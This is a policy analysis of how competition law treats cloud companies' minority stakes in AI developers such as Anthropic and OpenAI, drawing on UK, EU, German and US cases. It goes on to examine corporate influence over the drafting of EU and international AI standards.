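A competition authority can demand documents from everyone involved and, if it wins its case, can make an investor sell its shares. It needs legal grounds to do so, which can be that the stake gives the investor enough influence to count as a merger, that it may reduce competition, or that the two companies share directors. Countries differ most on how much influence makes a stake count as a merger.

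### When a stake counts as a merger

The European Commission reviews a deal under the EU Merger Regulation only if it gives one company lasting "decisive influence" over another, meaning the power to determine or veto its main strategic decisions. Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic, which carries no votes or board seat, falls far short of that.

The threshold is lower in the United Kingdom, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives the buyer "material influence" over how the other company behaves in its market. It can also review deals that give the buyer either of two higher levels of control, de facto control and outright voting control, and it treats a move from one level to the next as a new merger. When assessing influence, the CMA considers supply contracts, loans and the investor's standing in the industry as well as votes.

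The European Commission and the UK competition authority reached different results on Ryanair's stake in a rival airline, Aer Lingus. Ryanair bought nearly 30% of Aer Lingus and then tried to buy the rest. The Commission blocked the takeover in 2007 but could not make Ryanair sell the shares it already had, because they did not give it control. In 2013 the UK authority ordered Ryanair to cut its holding to 5%.

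Germany reviews purchases that reach 25% of a company's capital or votes, and smaller ones that bring "competitively significant influence". Non-voting shares count because reaching 25% of the capital is enough. Amazon would hold 23.6% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, just under the 25% threshold.

US merger law sets no minimum stake. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company to buy "the whole or any part" of another's shares if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. But the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires buyers to notify the government in advance only if they are acquiring voting shares worth more than a threshold, about $134 million in 2026. Buyers of up to 10% of the votes are exempt if they are passive, meaning that they buy only as an investment and don't intend to influence the company. The agencies don't usually accept that a competitor is passive,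 so Amazon could hardly have relied on this exemption.

Weber and Levesque explain in *Cloud service-AI partnerships* that Amazon and Google lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which do not have to be reported under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act until they convert. Anthropic's notes convert into Class N shares, whose holders cannot vote for directors, so even the conversion probably needs no filing. Microsoft did not report its investment in OpenAI because the investment did not give it control as the Act defines it and because OpenAI was a non-profit. OpenAI's business has since become an ordinary share-issuing company, so that reasoning no longer applies to new purchases of its voting shares.

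### When a stake lessens competition

An unreported purchase can still break section 7, and the government can challenge it many years later. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and sold it paint and fabric for its cars. The government sued in 1949. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake was unlawful because it gave du Pont an advantage over other suppliers, and du Pont eventually had to sell. Amazon also owns part of a large customer, but du Pont, unlike Amazon, could vote its shares and had people on General Motors' board.

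A later case dealt with non-voting shares. Dairy Farmers of America, a milk cooperative, owned half of each of two competing dairies in Kentucky. After the government sued, the cooperative gave up its voting rights in one of them. An appeals court held in 2005 that this was not a complete defence, because a stake can lessen competition even if the owner has no control. The next year, the cooperative agreed to sell its interest. An American authority that wanted to challenge Amazon's or Google's stake would probably start from this ruling.

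An agency challenging a minority stake would have to prove that it harms competition. Under the US agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, a stake can do so by letting the investor influence its rival, weakening the investor's incentive to compete, or giving the investor the rival's confidential information. The guidelines also presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points to the concentration index of an already concentrated market. If the agencies used the version of the index that counts part-ownership, Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would add that many points only at large market shares, such as 30% for Gemini and 25% for Claude. A full merger at those shares would add 1,500.

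The "solely for investment" exception in section 7 of the Clayton Act protects buyers who don't use their shares to reduce competition. It suits a pension fund better than a company that supplies, resells and competes with the business it part-owns. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it less reason to cut the prices of its own Nova models, but an authority that relied on this argument would be asking a judge to order the sale of a stake worth more than $200 billion over a price effect of perhaps 1% or 2%. The FTC's staff studied the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers for a year without judging whether any was legal.

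### Four British decisions

The CMA has come closest to testing these partnerships. Its early review of Microsoft's small investment in the French developer Mistral found no material influence. But according to the law firm Weil, the CMA used the case to explain how a contract alone could create such influence. For example, a developer might depend so heavily on one supplier of computing power, or one sales platform, that the supplier could shape its commercial policy.

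The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) applies this idea to Google. Google had no votes and no right to appoint a director, but it could consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. That right came from a private side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the letter only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

The CMA decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact, mostly about technical matters, and no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. The decision therefore supports Amodei's argument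 that having several backers leaves a developer freer than having one. But the CMA was assessing a much smaller relationship. Anthropic has since promised to spend well over $100 billion with Google, which would make it harder to treat Google as one supplier among several.

The CMA closed Amazon's case without deciding whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million needed for a review, and the two companies together did not supply 25% of any product or service in the country. Amazon had the right to advise Anthropic's managers and raise concerns with them, and the CMA wrote that such rights could in principle contribute to material influence.

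CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, had argued that the review should never have begun. It pointed out that the CMA itself had identified more than 300 competitors in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which products such as Claude run. CCIA was right about market share, which was what the test considered, but the count is little help in judging who could replace Claude, because most of the 300 are small.

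The outcome would probably be different today. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to review a deal if one company supplies at least a third of some product in the UK and has UK sales above £350 million, as long as the other has a UK connection. The two no longer have to sell the same thing. The ordinary sales threshold rose to £100 million, but Anthropic's UK sales have almost certainly passed that, since it earned $17 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

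Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a small developer, was the only one of the four that the CMA treated as a merger. Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff in March 2024, including two of the three founders, and paid for a licence to its technology, but did not buy the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) explains that a team and its know-how can amount to a business, because AI technology soon becomes obsolete without the people who develop it. Otherwise companies could avoid merger control by hiring a company's staff instead of buying the company.

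The CMA counted ChatGPT's users as Microsoft's, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, and so found that the deal met the 25% test. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, added less than 5 percentage points. The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi had few users, was not gaining more and had no features that rivals could not copy. If Microsoft tried to buy another chatbot company with UK users, the CMA could again add ChatGPT's share to Microsoft's own.

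### Why Microsoft's influence over OpenAI escaped review

The CMA began to look at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Before he returned, Microsoft announced that it had hired him and would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. The CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft had gone from influencing OpenAI to controlling it.

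The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of Altman's return to OpenAI. The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of his dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign. Microsoft could comment on the new board only through Altman, and its view was not decisive.

The evidence on ordinary business was more troubling. Microsoft's hold on computing power had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a possible collaboration with a software company in a field where Microsoft had its own product. The collaboration did not go ahead, although the software company later built something on OpenAI's models without OpenAI's help. This is one of the few documented cases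 in which a developer discussed a possible partner with its investor and then did not work with that partner. The CMA blacked out most of the details, so readers can't tell whether Microsoft objected.

OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. OpenAI had a reason to play down its dependence at first and to stress it later, when it wanted to restructure and loosen Microsoft's terms.

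The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI had raised money from other investors and made a deal with Apple. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft also relaxed its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first $1 billion investment in 2019, and the CMA normally has four months to act after a deal becomes public. It had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating because OpenAI sold nothing in the UK at the time. The CMA decided that Microsoft's further $10 billion investment in 2023 had not changed the level of influence, and only an increase to control could have given it a new period in which to act.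 It said it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns.

TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports critics' suspicion that government pressure to promote growth had shaped the result. The suspicion is understandable, because in January 2025 ministers had replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. TechRadar also notes that the decision came one day after the inquiry opened, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the authority had been asking for comments since December 2023, and the formal opening in March 2025 only started the legal time limit. The decision rests on contract changes that anyone can verify, and even a bolder authority would have had to explain how Microsoft was gaining control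 while losing exclusive rights.

### Brussels and Bonn

The European Commission reached a similar result in June 2024, when Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for competition, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so the Merger Regulation did not apply. She said the Commission would instead ask about the exclusive terms between the two companies under the ordinary rules against restrictive agreements. Those rules apply whether or not one company has influence over the other. They may suit AI partnerships better, because a contract can shut competitors out of a market even when nobody owns any shares. Microsoft and OpenAI have since dropped the exclusive terms.

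In November 2023, Germany's Federal Cartel Office decided that it could not review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger. It accepted that Microsoft had gained competitively significant influence over OpenAI in 2019 and deepened it in 2021, but German law also requires the target to have substantial business in Germany, and OpenAI had almost none at the time. The office warned that it would look again if Microsoft increased its influence. A year later it treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, but dropped that case because Inflection also did little business in Germany.

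The British and German authorities both found real influence but could not act on it, because the investors gained it before the developers had significant local sales. This will happen often with AI developers, since they need billions of dollars before they have customers, and most merger laws use local sales to determine whether authorities can review a deal.

### The Google search case

The only attempt to make a cloud company sell its stakes in AI developers came from a case about search engines. In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully kept its monopoly in search. That November, the Justice Department and a group of states proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its investments in companies, such as Anthropic, whose AI products answer users' questions. They feared that Google would use its money to control the technology most likely to replace search.

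Anthropic objected, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to Godoy of Reuters. The argument served Anthropic's interests but had some merit, because an order against one investor would not have affected the other partnerships.

The government dropped the demand on 7 March 2025, explaining that evidence it had since gathered showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space" (Mintz, 2025). In the same filing, the plaintiffs said they were still concerned that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies (VideoWeek, 2025). They now asked Google to notify them of such deals in advance, so that they could review purchases that the usual filing rules would miss. In a brief that May, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) argued that Google's strength in search gave it an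 advantage in generative AI and that giving notice would not threaten innovation.

Mehta refused even that in his ruling of 2 September 2025. According to ITIF (2025), a think tank that opposed breaking up Google, he would not ban or police conduct merely because it "could" harm competition in future. He also refused to order the sale of Chrome, writing that the plaintiffs had "overreached" (reprinted in Picker 2025, in *Antitrust*). The California Lawyers Association says he wanted stronger proof that Google's unlawful conduct, rather than the quality of its search engine, had preserved the monopoly. By that standard the original demand about Anthropic would almost certainly have failed, because Google's AI investments played no part in the violation.

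The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), filed on 5 December, bars Google from making a phone maker carry Gemini in return for its app store, or paying one to keep out a rival's AI product. Any deal that makes Gemini the default may last no more than a year. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which may use it in their own AI products. These terms protect Claude as a competitor of Gemini, but they do not affect Google's shares in Anthropic, its advice to Anthropic's managers or the price it charges for chips.

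Google appealed in January 2026 to overturn the finding that it broke the law, and the Justice Department and most of the states appealed in February to seek stronger remedies. Before the remedies trial, the plaintiffs had dropped their demand that Google sell its AI stakes, so winning their appeal would not easily revive it.

### Shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids the same person to be a director or officer of two competing companies, an arrangement known as an interlock. The government doesn't have to show any harm. "Person" can include a company, so an investor may also break the rule by putting a different employee on each board.

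The law has generous exceptions for large companies with small overlaps. An interlock is lawful if the competing sales of either company are less than 2% of its total sales. Microsoft's revenue in 2023 was about $212 billion, so it could have sold more than $4 billion of products that competed with OpenAI's and still qualified. The exception probably covered Reid Hoffman while he sat on both boards. Because the exception is based on current sales, two companies can share a director while their competition is still limited to research plans.

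Section 8 also mentions directors and officers but not observers. The CMA found that Microsoft never used its right under the 2019 and 2021 agreements to appoint a director to OpenAI's board. Microsoft had only an observer. The omission lets companies keep getting inside information through observers, which is what matters most in an interlock between competitors.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, tried to use the section in court. In November 2024 he added Microsoft, Hoffman and Dee Templeton, the Microsoft executive who had been the observer, to his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement in January 2025 arguing that a director's resignation does not by itself end such a claim, since the person could return. In March Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an immediate order against OpenAI. Hoffman and Templeton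 had both left OpenAI's boardroom, so an order on interlocks would have had little to stop. She offered an early trial on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose and left the antitrust claims for later, so her ruling did not settle whether the section covers board observers.

Anthropic's strategic investors have avoided the problem by taking no seats on its board, even as observers. Amazon and Google instead had consultation rights when the CMA reviewed their investments, and may still have them. Section 8 of the Clayton Act does not mention such rights either.

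### After the Anthropic listing

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its ties to the cloud companies have already attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more, Alba and colleagues report. The listing changed some of the facts that earlier decisions relied on. Amazon converted notes into shares, Google invested another $10 billion, and Anthropic's sales are now far larger than in 2024.

In the UK, the CMA would have until about 19 March 2027 to act if the conversion in November 2026 counted as a new deal. Anthropic would no longer be too small for the CMA to review. But the CMA would have to show that Amazon had gained material influence recently, and Amazon's contract for at least $110 billion of computing power is better evidence of that than its non-voting shares. If the CMA decided that Amazon had held material influence since 2023 or 2024, Amazon could argue that the deadline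 had passed, as it had for Microsoft.

Google also has a reporting duty that Amazon doesn't. Under a UK law in force since 2025, companies that the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status" must report a purchase worth at least £25 million that takes them to 15% of the shares or votes in a company with UK business. The CMA designated Google in October 2025 for its search business. Google's 13.4% is below the threshold, and its waivable cap of 14.99% would keep it there. If it waived the cap and bought enough to reach 15%, it would have to tell the CMA first.

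In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act sets no deadline for challenging an acquisition, and a change of government could revive interest in the stakes. Anthropic's investors could also make a case more likely by threatening to cut off its computing power or trying to influence its prices. Either would give prosecutors the evidence that the FTC's study lacked.

### Proposals to change the law

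The most modest proposal is to make companies report partnerships that the filing rules miss. Weber and Levesque report that Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, criticised the cloud companies in January 2024 for structuring their investments in ways that avoided a filing. A filing duty could cover convertible notes, non-voting shares and long supply contracts above a certain size. If this duty had existed, the CMA would not have learned of Google's side letter eighteen months late.

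CCIA and others object that heavier review discourages investment in young companies. This objection is strongest for small deals, where a few months' delay can put a company out of business, and weak for a $10 billion investment. A better objection is that the rule would send agencies thousands of ordinary supply contracts unless it applied only where the supplier also invests in the customer or competes with it. The UK has a narrower reporting duty, but it covers only a few designated companies and ignores supply contracts. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to report their acquisitions, but only those that give them control.

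Others want to separate the businesses. Lina Khan argued in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), before she chaired the FTC, that a company running an essential platform should not compete with the businesses that depend on it. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have applied the idea to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. A strict version would bar cloud providers from owning any AI developer. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini, and Amazon would have to give up either AWS or both Nova and its Anthropic shares.

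The United States tried something similar with railways. A 1906 law barred them from carrying goods they had produced, to stop them favouring their own coal over that of independent mines. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry the coal of a company in which it only owned shares. The railways kept their conflict of interest by moving the mines into separate companies. A modern ban would have to cover minority stakes and convertible notes from the start.

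Separation would also require Amazon to sell its 1.94 billion Anthropic shares, which were worth about $215 billion in early December. That is more than twice what Anthropic raised in its record listing, so Amazon could sell them only slowly or at a heavy discount. Companies that could not own each other's shares would also find it harder to arrange joint chip design. A ban on ownership would remove Amazon's financial reason to care whether Anthropic does well, but Anthropic would still depend on Amazon's machines. The foreclosure test suggests that this could make cutting Anthropic off in a shortage more attractive to Amazon.

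The third option leaves ownership unchanged and requires equal treatment. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which a Senate committee approved in 2022 but the full Senate never voted on, would have barred the largest platforms from unfairly favouring their own products. Narechania and Sitaraman also propose duties not to discriminate between customers. Such a duty might require cloud providers to offer similar developers similar prices and to allocate scarce chips by a fixed rule.

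Fixed rules for allocating chips are easier to write than to enforce. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips. Its own researchers ask for 60,000, a developer it part-owns asks for 40,000 and an independent developer asks for 30,000. If everyone gets the same fraction of their request, 77%, the researchers receive about 46,000 chips and the part-owned developer about 31,000. But if the researchers ask for 90,000, they receive about 56,000 and the part-owned developer only 25,000. An outside customer that exaggerates its needs risks paying for chips it can't use, whereas the researchers spend their employer's money. A regulator would therefore need to check how many chips the researchers needed, and the people best able to judge that work for the company.

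### Conflicts that present law does not reach

Competition authorities almost everywhere would review a takeover of Anthropic by Amazon or Google, a board seat for either investor, or a contract that let either decide whom Anthropic could sell to. The law is much weaker against what these companies have actually done.

In theory, section 7 of the US Clayton Act covers a company's incentive to compete less hard against a rival it partly owns. But American authorities have little reason to bring a difficult case over an effect they can't measure without the companies' private data on which customers switch between Claude, Nova and Gemini. In Europe and the UK, merger control doesn't cover a stake too small to bring influence, even if the stake raises prices.

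The laws on monopoly and dominance can restrain a cloud provider that favours its own models when chips run short, but only if it has great market power. US courts have rarely found a monopoly where a company had less than half the market, and AWS, the largest cloud provider, has less than half. Even a monopolist has only a limited duty under US law to supply its rivals. If Amazon kept scarce chips for its own Nova models, Anthropic would have to rely on its contract.

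Confidential information has the least protection. Competition law forbids rivals to share their price plans in order to compete less, but Anthropic lawfully gives AWS its data so that AWS can run its machines and bill its customers. An employee who passed that data to the team that prices Nova would break Amazon's promises to Anthropic, but competition authorities in most countries could not punish the leak unless it formed part of a wider agreement or an abuse of market power. Binding commitments protect sellers on Amazon's European shops because the Commission built a case around that business, and nobody has brought a similar case for AI developers in the cloud.

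## Who writes the technical standards

Laws on AI tend to state an aim, such as that companies must test risky systems before selling them, and leave the details to technical standards. Engineers employed by AI companies help write those standards. A company that shapes a standard can gain an advantage over a competitor without owning the competitor's shares or seeing its data. Competition authorities seldom investigate this, because governments want the companies to help write the standards.

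Most standards bodies are private, and companies are usually free to ignore their specifications. The European Union gives some of these specifications more weight. Products that meet a European "harmonised standard" are legally presumed to comply with the matching EU law. The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Most sellers will probably follow them, because otherwise they would have to persuade regulators in some other way that their products comply.

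### From proposal to publication

The AI Act's standards come from Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. Usually a national standards body or a committee proposes a new standard, and whoever writes the proposal has a large say in what the standard will cover. For the AI Act, the European Commission itself asked for standards in May 2023, on ten subjects including risk management, transparency and human oversight.

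A working group then drafts the text. National standards bodies appoint its experts, but in the group the experts speak for themselves and their employers. A convenor runs the meetings and decides when the group has reached consensus, and an editor maintains the text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, interviewed more than ten people involved in this work. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and so shape the draft from the start. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write the text.

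When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open it to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The committee then has to accept or reject the comments, and defending one can take months of meetings.

National standards bodies vote on the standards, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. Each body decides its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. A company can join the mirror committee in every country where it has a branch, so Google can argue its case in several countries and a small German firm in only one. One expert described a meeting in which seven people from different countries agreed with each other, and it then emerged that "they all have the same line manager".

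The legal presumption begins only after Commission officials have checked that a harmonised standard matches the law and the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess drafts of earlier standards. Ernst & Young has staff in JTC 21 and clients in the industry, and the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

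Companies pay for their experts' time and travel, and pay membership fees to the national bodies. The standards bodies also earn money by selling the finished standards. The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that these grants total about €4.2 million a year on average, for standards on every subject, not only AI. The four organisations can take part in the discussions but cannot vote.

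### How one sentence can favour a company

The AI Act requires the seller of a high-risk system to test it and to keep records of the tests. A standard has to turn that duty into instructions. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Three invented sentences show how much can depend on the drafting:

| Possible wording | What the seller has to show | Who gains |
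|---|---|---|
| The provider shall record each test, the data used, the result and a pass mark fixed in advance. | Whether the system passed | Sellers whose systems pass, and buyers who want to compare |
| The provider shall have a testing procedure and should record results where appropriate. | That a procedure exists | Sellers with good paperwork and poor results |
| The provider shall store every test output for every version in an automated system. | That it owns or rents such a system | Large companies that have one, and cloud providers that rent one out |

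An engineer could defend any of the three in good faith. Storing every output, for instance, makes accidents easier to investigate. But suppose the storage system costs €300,000 a year to run. A company with 1,000 high-risk products pays €300 per product, while a start-up with two pays €150,000 per product, possibly to a cloud provider that competes with it. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The company that proposed the sentence need not have intended this effect, since engineers naturally recommend what already works for them.

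The Commission reviews standards against a checklist that includes whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. The middle sentence would probably fail that review, but the last would pass because it is clear and anyone can check compliance, even though it helps large companies more than the others do.

The definitions in a standard matter as much as its instructions. The AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas international standards on AI management have treated risk as a threat to the organisation. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified women a year, a repair would cost €500,000 and the seller expects to lose €50,000 in lawsuits. A seller that considers only risk to itself can document the fault and leave the tool alone because the repair costs more than the lawsuits, while an assessment of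 risk to applicants would have to count the harm to the women. An expert who worked on both the European and the international standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights.

### Two committees that companies captured

American courts have examined in detail two cases in which companies used standards bodies against competitors. Neither case concerns software, but both depended on features that AI standards committees share.

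The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 American states had written into their laws by the time of the dispute. One part of the code covers the device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, sold one with a short time delay, and in 1971 it won a large customer from McDonnell & Miller.

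A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, John James, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurance company, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a time delay was acceptable. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who could answer it without consulting the other members because the reply counted as unofficial. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead and suggested that a device with a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

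Hydrolevel learned of the letter in 1972 from a former customer and asked for a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee, and he helped draft part of the reply. ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but added a caution that did little to help Hydrolevel. Hydrolevel sued, and McDonnell & Miller and the insurance company settled. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable too, although it had gained nothing from the scheme. ASME's officials had acted with its apparent authority, and the Court reasoned that a standards body would guard against such abuse only if it were liable for it.

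In the Hydrolevel case, a company gained an advantage over a competitor by controlling how the boiler code was interpreted, without changing its text. Vague wording in AI rules gives companies a continuing opportunity to do the same, because whoever later answers questions about the wording can decide what it means.

The other case concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes and most American states and cities adopt. Indian Head made plastic pipe for electrical wiring, which competed with steel pipe. An expert panel approved a proposal to allow plastic pipe in the 1981 edition, and the association's members had to vote on it at their 1980 annual meeting. Anyone could join the association and vote. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipe, and other steel companies recruited 230 new members and paid their fees and expenses.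 Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them where to sit and how to vote. The members rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390.

Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had got round the rules without breaking them. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before the tripling that American competition law requires. Allied Tube argued that because governments would adopt the code, it had been trying to influence legislation, which the law protects. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1988, holding that a private association whose members have a financial interest in the result is not a legislature, and that companies may not use its procedures to shut out a competitor.

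The steel companies got in because the standards process was open. An expert panel had considered the evidence and approved plastic pipe, but a room full of people who had joined to vote once overruled it.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the people on JTC 21. Under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal who else takes part or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they were on the committee or were named by other members, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources.

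It found 143 people on the committee. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, which together made up 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. Fewer than a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations. Microsoft had four employees on the committee, IBM four, Amazon two and Google at least one. Huawei also had four. More than half of the company representatives worked for European businesses, most of which sent one person.

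The group acknowledges that the list is incomplete and relies on what people wrote about themselves. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could range from 39%, if the search missed only people from outside industry, to 68%, if it missed only people from industry. Consultants may also be overrepresented because they have a reason to advertise themselves on LinkedIn.

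The Commission at first agreed with Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied the majority of participants. In its reply of February 2026, however, it reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, based on a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. The committee may have changed in the meantime, but the whole difference could also come from consultants describing themselves as independent. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 65 of the 143 people, or 45%, worked for neither companies nor consultancies. Adding the 24 consultants would raise the figure to 62%. CEN and CENELEC keep the survey's results on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or how they described themselves.

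Neither count is good evidence about frontier developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together had seven known employees among the 143, or 5%, and Corporate Europe Observatory named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. "Industry" here also includes medical-device makers, telecoms companies and testing firms such as DEKRA, which would gain from strict requirements because customers must pay to have compliance checked. White and Larsson (2025), researchers at Lund University, describe standards as the product of conflict and compromise between interests that don't necessarily serve a single cause.

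The roles companies play in the work are more worrying than the head count. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Microsoft hosted a plenary meeting of JTC 21 in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, but can choose how hard to argue for it.

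Companies also held many of the seats on the national mirror committees for which Corporate Europe Observatory could find member lists. They supplied more than half of the French members and 30 of the 52 Dutch members. In Britain, which still takes part in European standard-setting despite leaving the EU, civil society had two of the 89 members.

The Commission has responded to the charge of dominance by saying that standards need people who know how AI systems are built, and that the companies which must follow the standards have a legitimate interest in them. This is a good reason to include companies, but it doesn't explain why a company needs people in several delegations. Other groups also take part in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, one of the four organisations with EU grants, runs the working group on risk management and quality management, where much of the important text is written.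 The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group. But participation is harder than the rules suggest. One person from a non-profit said it had taken nine months to get access to the documents.

### Texts that begin at the international level

JTC 21 often starts from international standards. CEN and CENELEC say the committee's job includes adopting standards from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat.

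Little is publicly known about who does the work in SC 42. The most recent general count of ISO participants that Corporate Europe Observatory could find dates from 2004, before SC 42 existed. In January 2025 SC 42's chair was a Huawei vice-president, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia ran some of its working groups. The Observatory found named editors for seven of the international standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of the editors worked for companies, two of them for Microsoft. People who had worked on both committees told the Observatory that large technology companies dominated SC 42 far more than they did JTC 21.

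The best-documented dispute over an AI standard began there. ISO/IEC 42001, an SC 42 standard, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Its editor came from Microsoft and then became JTC 21's editor on the same subject. According to an expert who worked on both committees, American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. That would have suited any company that already followed it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have since obtained certificates showing that they follow it.

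Other experts objected that the international standard dealt with organisations, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The argument delayed work on the European standard by more than a year. The Commission then assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable, because it differed from the AI Act on the meaning of risk and the purpose of quality management. JTC 21 went through the international standard line by line and kept only the parts that fitted the Act.

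The result was a separate European standard, EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that it became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act when the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal in October. It covers only quality management, so sellers of high-risk systems still have no such legal shortcut for the Act's other requirements.

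The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 did not get it, but some of them may have benefited when Parliament and the member states postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amending law gives late standards and slow national authorities as reasons. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had deliberately dragged out work on the standards. They offered no proof, and the committee could easily have been late anyway, because it had been asked to write its first standards on fundamental rights.

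The delays also left fewer people writing the standards. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Such experts disproportionately work for employers that can spare them. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

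### NIST and CAISI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a publicly funded government agency, so its own staff write its AI guidance and no committee of companies votes on it. NIST publishes drafts, invites comments and holds workshops. For its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, it received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. It put the comments online, so readers can compare what a company asked for with what NIST wrote. Nobody outside JTC 21 can do this for that committee's standards.

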